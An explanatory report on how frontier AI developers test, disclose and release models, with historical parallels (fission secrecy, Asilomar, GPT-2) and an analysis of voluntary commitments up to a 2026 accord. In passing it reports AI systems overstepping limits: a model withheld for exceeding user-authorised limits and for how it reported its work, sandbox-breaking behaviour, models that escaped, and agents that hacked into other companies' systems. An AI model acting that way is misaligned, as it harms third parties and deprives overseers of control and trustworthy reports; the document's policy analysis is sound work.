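# Disclosure, testing and release duties of frontier AI developers, and the limits of voluntary commitments

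## What happens before a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, read images and operate a computer. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. There are few of them because the work is so expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to guide, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because they need a threshold that can be measured.

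A developer knows what its model can do long before the public does. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Selected partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, got access at the start of April, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026). Ordinary subscribers waited until June for Claude Fable 5, a newer model with many of the same abilities and extra safeguards. In the months between, Anthropic largely decided for itself what to test, whom to tell and when to give others access.

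### From the end of training to launch

Training has two parts. During pre-training, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text, images and other data, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so they get their first capability results before the model is final.

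Some of those results are ordinary scores in mathematics or programming. Others come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or cause such harm itself. A low score means little if the testers did not try hard, because a model can fail a task if it lacks the right tools or a well-worded request. Drawing out a model's best performance in a test is called elicitation. Testers may give the model software tools or many attempts, and they often use what Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) calls "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version.

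The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, withhold release or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, quotes one that Anthropic used at the time: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers set these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links them to tests, safeguards and decisions. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. These policies began as voluntary commitments, public promises that no statute required, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

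So far, only the company's staff have the test results, and only the company decides what to test next. Outsiders can read the safety framework but cannot see the scores, and often do not know the model exists.

If a new model scores above the company's threshold for cyberattacks, the developer builds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), and tightens security around the weights, the numerical parameters produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. It also has to choose how strict to be. Anthropic tuned the safeguards on Fable 5 conservatively, and they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes over harmless requests. Five months later, the company recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and called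 the newer safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Customers notice such a drop in blocks at once, but they have a much harder time telling whether the protection held and must rely mostly on the company's own measurements.

Employees may meanwhile have started to use the model for real work. Use of a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release, is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Internal use carries its own risks, but it also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use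 of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations, the tests done before outside users get a model, had not caught them. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. The public learned of this from OpenAI's own account in July 2026.

The new model next goes to external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the company that test its models or check its safety claims. Some are nonprofits. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release.

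These evaluators know more than the public but much less than the developer, which usually sets the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a standard stating that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The version under test can also differ from the one customers later receive. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR had worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model, and that Anthropic had another internal model.

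Outside assessors have begun to get wider access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four that will work with internal material such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

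The company then decides whether to release the model. Under the safety framework OpenAI updated in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. The group judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

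Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits users had authorised and on how it told them about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision can also depend on rival developers if a safety framework has a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard or a pause depend on what those rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it judged to be a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder added that such adjustments must not increase overall risk.

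If the company decides to release the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, limits, tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 123 pages. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on training data, outside testing, how Anthropic reached its release decision and how the model did against the thresholds. For most readers, the card is the first detailed evidence about the model, and it usually comes out at launch, after the company has made its decision. The developer writes the card, and NPR reported that it can give little detail on how the developer reached its test results.

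### Forms of release

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ most in what the developer can still do afterwards.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can do later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The company's own staff | Restrict or end all use | OpenAI's model for long tasks, July 2026 |
| Restricted release | Selected users, under conditions | Monitor use, change safeguards, withdraw a user's access | Claude Mythos 5 |
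| Public access through an interface | Any customer, through an app or an API (a channel by which other software sends requests to the model) | The same, for every user at once | Claude Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a new version and hope that people switch to it | DeepSeek R1 |

A developer can combine different forms of release. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a single model in two configurations, according to the system card Anthropic published for both. The public gets the one with safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and a small number of trusted partners get the one without. A developer can also change the form of release over time. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security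 work and planned to use the findings when releasing later models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this kind of gradual opening, known as staged release, because developers and defenders can watch what happens at each step.

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, every request passes through them, so the developer can spot abuse, close an account, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over a copy once someone downloads the model's weights. Whoever downloads them can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, connect it to other software and pass it on, without the developer's knowledge. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down the page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real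 barrier for casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model directly, small companies can adapt it to neglected languages or specialist work, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the tests before release have to cover more, because the developer can't fix a mistake afterwards and must expect strangers to remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained copies for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its high capability thresholds.

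### What the developer knows, and what it owes

At every step above, the developer knows more than anyone else about the model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot close this gap by repeating the work because it costs too much, and leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Bengio and colleagues accept that withholding details about training data can legitimately protect intellectual property, a competitive position or the model's security, but add that it can also hide bad practice.

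People who think this position creates obligations may mean any of three duties. The duty to evaluate requires a developer to find out what its model can do. The duty to disclose requires it to tell the people who need to know. The duty to decide responsibly about release requires it to act sensibly on what it has found when choosing whether, when and in what form to let others use the model.

A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. Suppose a developer tests its new model thoroughly, discovers that it can break into a program that thousands of hospitals run, shelves the model and tells no one. It tested the model well and was responsible to keep it back. But the hospitals still run the flawed program, and the next developer whose model can break into it may be less careful.

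All three duties are hard to rely on because the developer knows most about a model and also gains most from releasing it. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars earns nothing from customers until they can use it, and each week of extra testing risks losing some of them to a less cautious rival. Developers also have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would damage their reputation and they might end up in court. The decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview are evidence that companies do sometimes hold back. They are weaker evidence about how often companies should have held back and did not, because the same companies hold the results needed to find out.

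People disagree about who should make the final decision. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that the companies largely wrote the thresholds themselves. They argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee them, because everyone bears the risks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, told the press in September 2026 that the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

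## Why would reaching a capability first create duties?

Any company with a dangerous product should test it, warn people about it and be careful about who gets it. Some people think the first company to reach a dangerous capability owes more than its competitors do. It may be the only one that knows of the danger, it controls whether others get the capability, it exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and rivals will react to whatever it does. These are separate arguments, and some weaken once a competitor catches up.

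### Knowing of a danger before anyone else

A person who alone knows of a serious danger should warn those at risk, at least if doing so requires little sacrifice. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability is often the only one that knows it exists, so it should warn the people the capability could harm.

A company could avoid this duty by never running the test, so the argument also requires a duty to evaluate. A harder problem is that a public warning can increase the danger. If a company announces that a model can break into hospital software, criminals also learn what to look for.

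Software security has a routine for handling newly found flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, waits a set time for a repair, and then publishes. The delay protects users, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem. The routine fits AI well when a model has found specific flaws in specific programs, as happened before the restricted releases of 2026.

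Software vulnerability disclosure is a poor model when the danger is a general ability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made this objection in 2019, when OpenAI used the language of disclosure to explain why it was withholding a text generator. No vendor could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The finder of a software flaw is also usually an outsider who can press the maker by threatening to publish, whereas a frontier developer finds the danger in its own product, so nobody outside can set it a deadline.

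### Controlling who gets it

Anyone who can decide whether something dangerous spreads is responsible for deciding carefully. Until a rival catches up, the first developer of a capability decides whether anyone else gets it, so the developer must weigh the likely harm before publishing, selling or giving it away. This argument is weaker when the developer has less control over whether the capability spreads. The best-known test of how much control a discoverer has is a dispute among physicists in 1939 and 1940.

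The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms could split, and he asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Both men wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the chance of one, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

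By mid-March, teams at Columbia and in Paris had each found that splitting atoms release neutrons. The Paris team published. Szilard's circle then cabled its leader, Frédéric Joliot, and asked him to hold back further results. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help. Joliot refused because he believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to those that broke it. A mistaken American press release had also made him think the main facts were already public.

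On April 22, 1939, the French team published an estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes.

Szilard kept trying, with more success. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, which made it a practical material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists then got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course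 of the war. That summer a committee of physicists under Gregory Breit began to screen American papers on fission, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit.

So a discoverer can still have useful control after the basic idea is public, because later details matter. But the physicists had advantages that AI developers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the work, nearly all important American papers passed through one editor's office, and sceptics were won over because of a world war. The physicists also held back only their papers while continuing the research that led to the bomb, so their example is a much better argument for keeping a discovery from others than for stopping work.

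### People who never agreed to the risk

It is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their agreement unless there is a good reason and careful protection. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it. Its developer therefore owes them protection, and perhaps a say in whether to take that risk.

A strict rule against putting people at risk without their consent would forbid almost everything, because nobody can get consent from the whole world. Cars and medicines put strangers at risk, and withholding a useful technology can also hurt people who had no say in the decision. A weaker rule is still defensible, which is that a company should not be the only judge of whether its reason for imposing a risk is good enough. This rule applies to the tenth company to reach a capability as much as to the first, although the first has less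 experience to go on.

Biologists faced the problem in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer among the public and urged Berg to stop. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

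Participants at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with protection matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of protection, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. They deferred some experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes.

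The safety frameworks of AI developers have much the same design as the biologists' safeguards. But the biologists were trying to keep their bacteria inside the laboratory, while a company that sells a model intends to release it.

Asilomar did less well at giving outsiders a say. The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military use from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology, but left him out. Governments dealt with weapons separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

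### Effects on rivals

Someone who can foresee how others will react to a decision shares some responsibility for the reaction. The first developer can foresee that a demonstration will show rivals what is possible and that other developers may adopt its precautions as standard practice, so it should consider both effects before it acts. A single publication can have large effects. Joliot's paper helped to start government research in two countries that would soon be at war.

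A leader's restraint may also affect its rivals in unwelcome ways, though it can't answer for everything they do. While Berg's laboratory held back, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used a technique that Mertz had helped develop to clone genes from less worrying material. Both signed the call for a pause in July 1974, and in November Stanford applied for a patent on their behalf. Competition then put pressure on the safety rules. In 1977 a California laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified, and kept working with the results after it discovered the mistake. Yi quotes an observer who found that among the young scientists in Boyer's laboratory "it seemed almost chic not to know" the rules.

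### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to apply these ideas to a language model when it announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics, it produced reasonable text about half the time.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a paper and a much smaller version of its language model, but withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion.

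Researchers were used to sharing their models, and some suspected that OpenAI was withholding its full model to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given them some reason for suspicion. It briefed selected journalists in advance, according to The Next Web, and EFF complained that a few of them could use the full model while academics could not. OpenAI also published only a short list of risks, with no detailed assessment to support it. IEEE Spectrum recalled the researcher Zachary Lipton's remark that the most notable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was.

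OpenAI then released larger versions of the model, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four research organisations studied the model in the meantime. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full one would add little danger. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered this too low to rely on the detector alone.

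OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, had monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had the skill or plans to attempt it. The researchers thought media coverage of the launch had prompted these discussions, which would mean that the warning about misuse had itself attracted some people interested in it.

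The lack of misuse does not settle whether OpenAI was right to delay the release. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need one, and nobody could tell from the forums what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The nine months of follow-up research suggests the delay was more than a publicity stunt, though OpenAI may have been both worried and glad of the attention. The more useful criticism is that outsiders could not check the danger when OpenAI announced it. To address this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering.

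### The case for openness

Some critics go further and think that withholding makes the world more dangerous. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) contains many of their reasons, although Bostrom, a philosopher, is wary of openness in the long run.

The most serious reason is that a powerful enough capability could let a company, or whoever controls it, dominate the rest of society. A company that keeps such a capability from everyone else for safety's sake still has that power. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

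Openness can also make the technology safer. Developers get much less feedback on a model's safety than on its performance, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Defenders also need access. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly so that people could learn to detect its output, and it found that detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate. Public knowledge may also be a defence. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because everybody learned that photographs could be fake.

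Finally, a developer can learn from gradual public release about uses that its private testers didn't think of. Within months, outsiders had turned GPT-2 into tools for completing code and correcting grammar, and OpenAI could watch how people used each version before it released a larger one.

These reasons are strongest when harm builds up slowly enough for people to adapt, and much weaker when one misuse could kill thousands before anyone could learn from it. Zhang accepts this and would restrict access to what he calls destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses. Gradual release also needs good security. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

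Bostrom worries most about the last stage before extremely advanced AI. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can wait and still stay ahead. If everyone has the same code, a developer that waits will be overtaken by one that does not. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing code and research does the most harm when advanced AI is close.

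On this view, a developer can keep its model's weights private and still tell the public what the model can do and how the developer plans to control it. That addresses most of the case for openness, but not the worry about power. Bostrom concedes that a company free to stop sharing when the stakes rise has made no credible promise to share.

### When a rival is weeks behind

According to TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), Lipton thought that tens of strong laboratories could each have made the same advance as GPT-2 in a month or two. If so, it seems pointless for one company to hold back.

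Lipton was roughly right about the capability, but release took longer. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish one, partly to show it could be done. A rival that can match a capability may still withhold it, and the leader's example can affect that choice.

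Withholding a capability achieves less when a rival is close behind. By November 2019 others had released larger models, and keeping GPT-2 back would have protected almost nobody. But a few weeks may be enough for a software maker to repair a flaw, and the duty to warn becomes more urgent when people have only those weeks to prepare. The duty to protect people who never agreed to the risk still applies in full. If every company excuses itself because another would have gone ahead anyway, the harm becomes certain. Companies may also give up on secrecy too early. Fermi saw no point in it after the first French paper in 1939, but the figure for carbon's neutron absorption, which was worth withholding, was still to come.

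Companies that reach a capability soon after the leader have most of the same duties. They can't plead ignorance of a danger that the leader has announced, and their versions may have weaker safeguards. They need to issue a warning only if the leader didn't, but they must test their own models and decide responsibly about releasing them.

It can do this well only if it knows what to look for. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the essential first step towards making plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. They had not seen how their work related to fission. A paper by Louis Turner at Princeton could have shown them, but Szilard had persuaded him to withhold it. A leader that wants its followers to be careful has to tell them, at least in private, what to be careful about.

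## What have developers promised?

Frontier developers have publicly accepted parts of the duties to evaluate, disclose and decide responsibly about release, mainly in four texts. The White House obtained a set of commitments in July 2023, and a summit at Bletchley Park in England produced a statement on government testing that November. A summit in Seoul produced a third text in May 2024, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. All four texts are voluntary, so a company's obligations under them depend heavily on the exact wording.

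### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The most important was on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails and how people could misuse it. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination.

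The developers also promised to publish a report on each significant release, covering their safety evaluations and the model's main limitations. They could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. They made further commitments to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and share information about risks with governments and one another.

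In the introduction to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House declared that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them, but the commitments themselves were much weaker. None of the eight specified what a company should do if a test went badly. A company could find that its model could help someone make a weapon, describe this carefully in its report, and release the model anyway without breaking its promises on testing and reporting. The promise of red-teaming also applied only to public releases, so a company could use an untested model internally for months and still keep that promise.

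### How a few words of scope change a duty

The July promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of models then on the market included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank in Washington, pointed out this wording within days.

In September the administration announced *Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). These companies agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered any model more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the promise.

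Suppose capability is a single score, the best model on the market scores 100, and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company then builds a model that scores 95, the September wording commits it to red-teaming the model and reporting on it. The July wording commits it to neither, even though the model can do nearly everything the leader's can and may have weaker safeguards.

The July wording is defensible if the main worry is unknown capabilities, because the leader has already shown what a model at 95 can do. But a company that catches up still needs to know whether its own safeguards work, so the September wording fits the duties of followers better. However, it also covers weak models, such as the first serious effort of a company far behind, for which an elaborate biological weapons test would be a waste of time. The September text dealt with this by calling for attention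 to each danger "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Neither version covers a model that is weaker overall but better at something dangerous. For example, a model that scores 90 overall but is the best in the world at designing viruses falls outside the July wording. It also falls outside the September wording if the same company already has a model that scores 100. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means at the date of signing, the promises cover nearly every serious model since 2023, but if it means at the date of each release, the July promises bind only whichever company is about to take the lead.

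The newcomers' text was also looser because it described red-teaming and information sharing as subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, unlike the laws they must obey, so they could cite a confidentiality clause as a reason not to share a warning.

### The understanding at Bletchley

On November 2, 2023, government leaders and ten companies and AI laboratories met at Bletchley Park to discuss who should test new models. The UK government published the result as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the session's chair. The participants "recognised the importance of" working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test, that governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test too, and that models should be tested before and after deployment.

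Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, described a firmer arrangement in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). He announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. Until then, he said, only the developers had tested new models, and "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

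The statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model, give testers a minimum number of days or wait for their results. Companies may have promised more in private, but nobody has published the full terms. That makes it hard for anyone, including the company, to show whether it kept its word. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the time that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

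Even so, the summit helped start the practice of outside testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose first task was to prepare to evaluate the next generation of models. Three years later, the institute was among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before release.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul on May 21, 2024, were the first of these texts to deal with what happens after a bad result. Sixteen organisations signed, including the main American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government later added more to the list.

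Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and check how close its models are to reaching them. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

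This is the strongest promise in the four texts because it covers development as well as release. But the company sets the thresholds, and nobody else has to approve them, though it should take advice from "trusted actors", including its own government where appropriate. The company also judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Two companies with identical models could therefore follow the rule honestly and reach opposite decisions if one is more optimistic than the other.

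The Seoul text also defines its scope better than the 2023 commitments. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer whose model matches the leader's has the same obligations, though one whose model is slightly less capable may not be covered.

Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they can withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and the damage from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share such details with trusted actors, including their governments, "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the commitments. The provision on outsiders is weaker still. A company must explain how, "if at all", it involves governments, academics and the public in judging its risks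 and its compliance, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version it adopted in April 2025, turns these commitments into a procedure. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one.

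Suppose a new model answers difficult questions about growing viruses unusually well. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which are easy enough to repeat as training goes on. If the scores suggest the model may be near a threshold, specialists can investigate more slowly, for instance by checking whether the model's instructions would work in practice.

If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs these safeguards during development, because a dangerous enough model could cause harm if someone stole it or it acted on its own. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

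OpenAI's leadership then decides. It can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or act without one, and the board can reverse the decision. So crossing a threshold starts a review, and people with an interest in the product make the final judgement. The competitor clause also lets the leadership relax a safeguard.

A sensible reason to let people override the procedure is that tests can be wrong in either direction. A company that followed its scores mechanically might release a dangerous model because the tests had missed the danger. An override that could only make decisions stricter would deal with that problem, but OpenAI's can also make them less strict.

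### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, but neither company signed the accord.

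The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
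4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The concern about break-ins was topical because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the companies accept that governments might later write these measures into law.

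The Accord has no legal force and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg described it as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

A legal analysis in the National Law Review is more favorable to the design. Banks and public companies already combine internal controls with independent audits and oversight by directors, so that managers are not the only people judging whether their own controls work. Such a system may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because auditors can still check whether a company's controls work after the technology changes.

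The same analysis finds serious gaps in the part about auditors. The signatories did not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, what the auditor must test or how. A company can hire and pay its own auditor and need not publish the report. The Accord also doesn't specify what the board should do if the auditor finds something alarming. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

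The Accord also omits the central features of the Seoul commitments. It has no capability thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. Companies agreed to fix problems, but not to delay release until they had fixed them. The five signatories that develop models as their main AI business (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had all signed at Seoul, and nothing in the Accord cancels those promises.

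### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no dates until December 3, 2026, when officials met the six companies. The White House then published a list of milestones, whose verbs differ in strength. CNA (2026) quotes most of the list. The companies "agreed to" do three things by December 31, 2026: form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce the technical controls. They "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. But they only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

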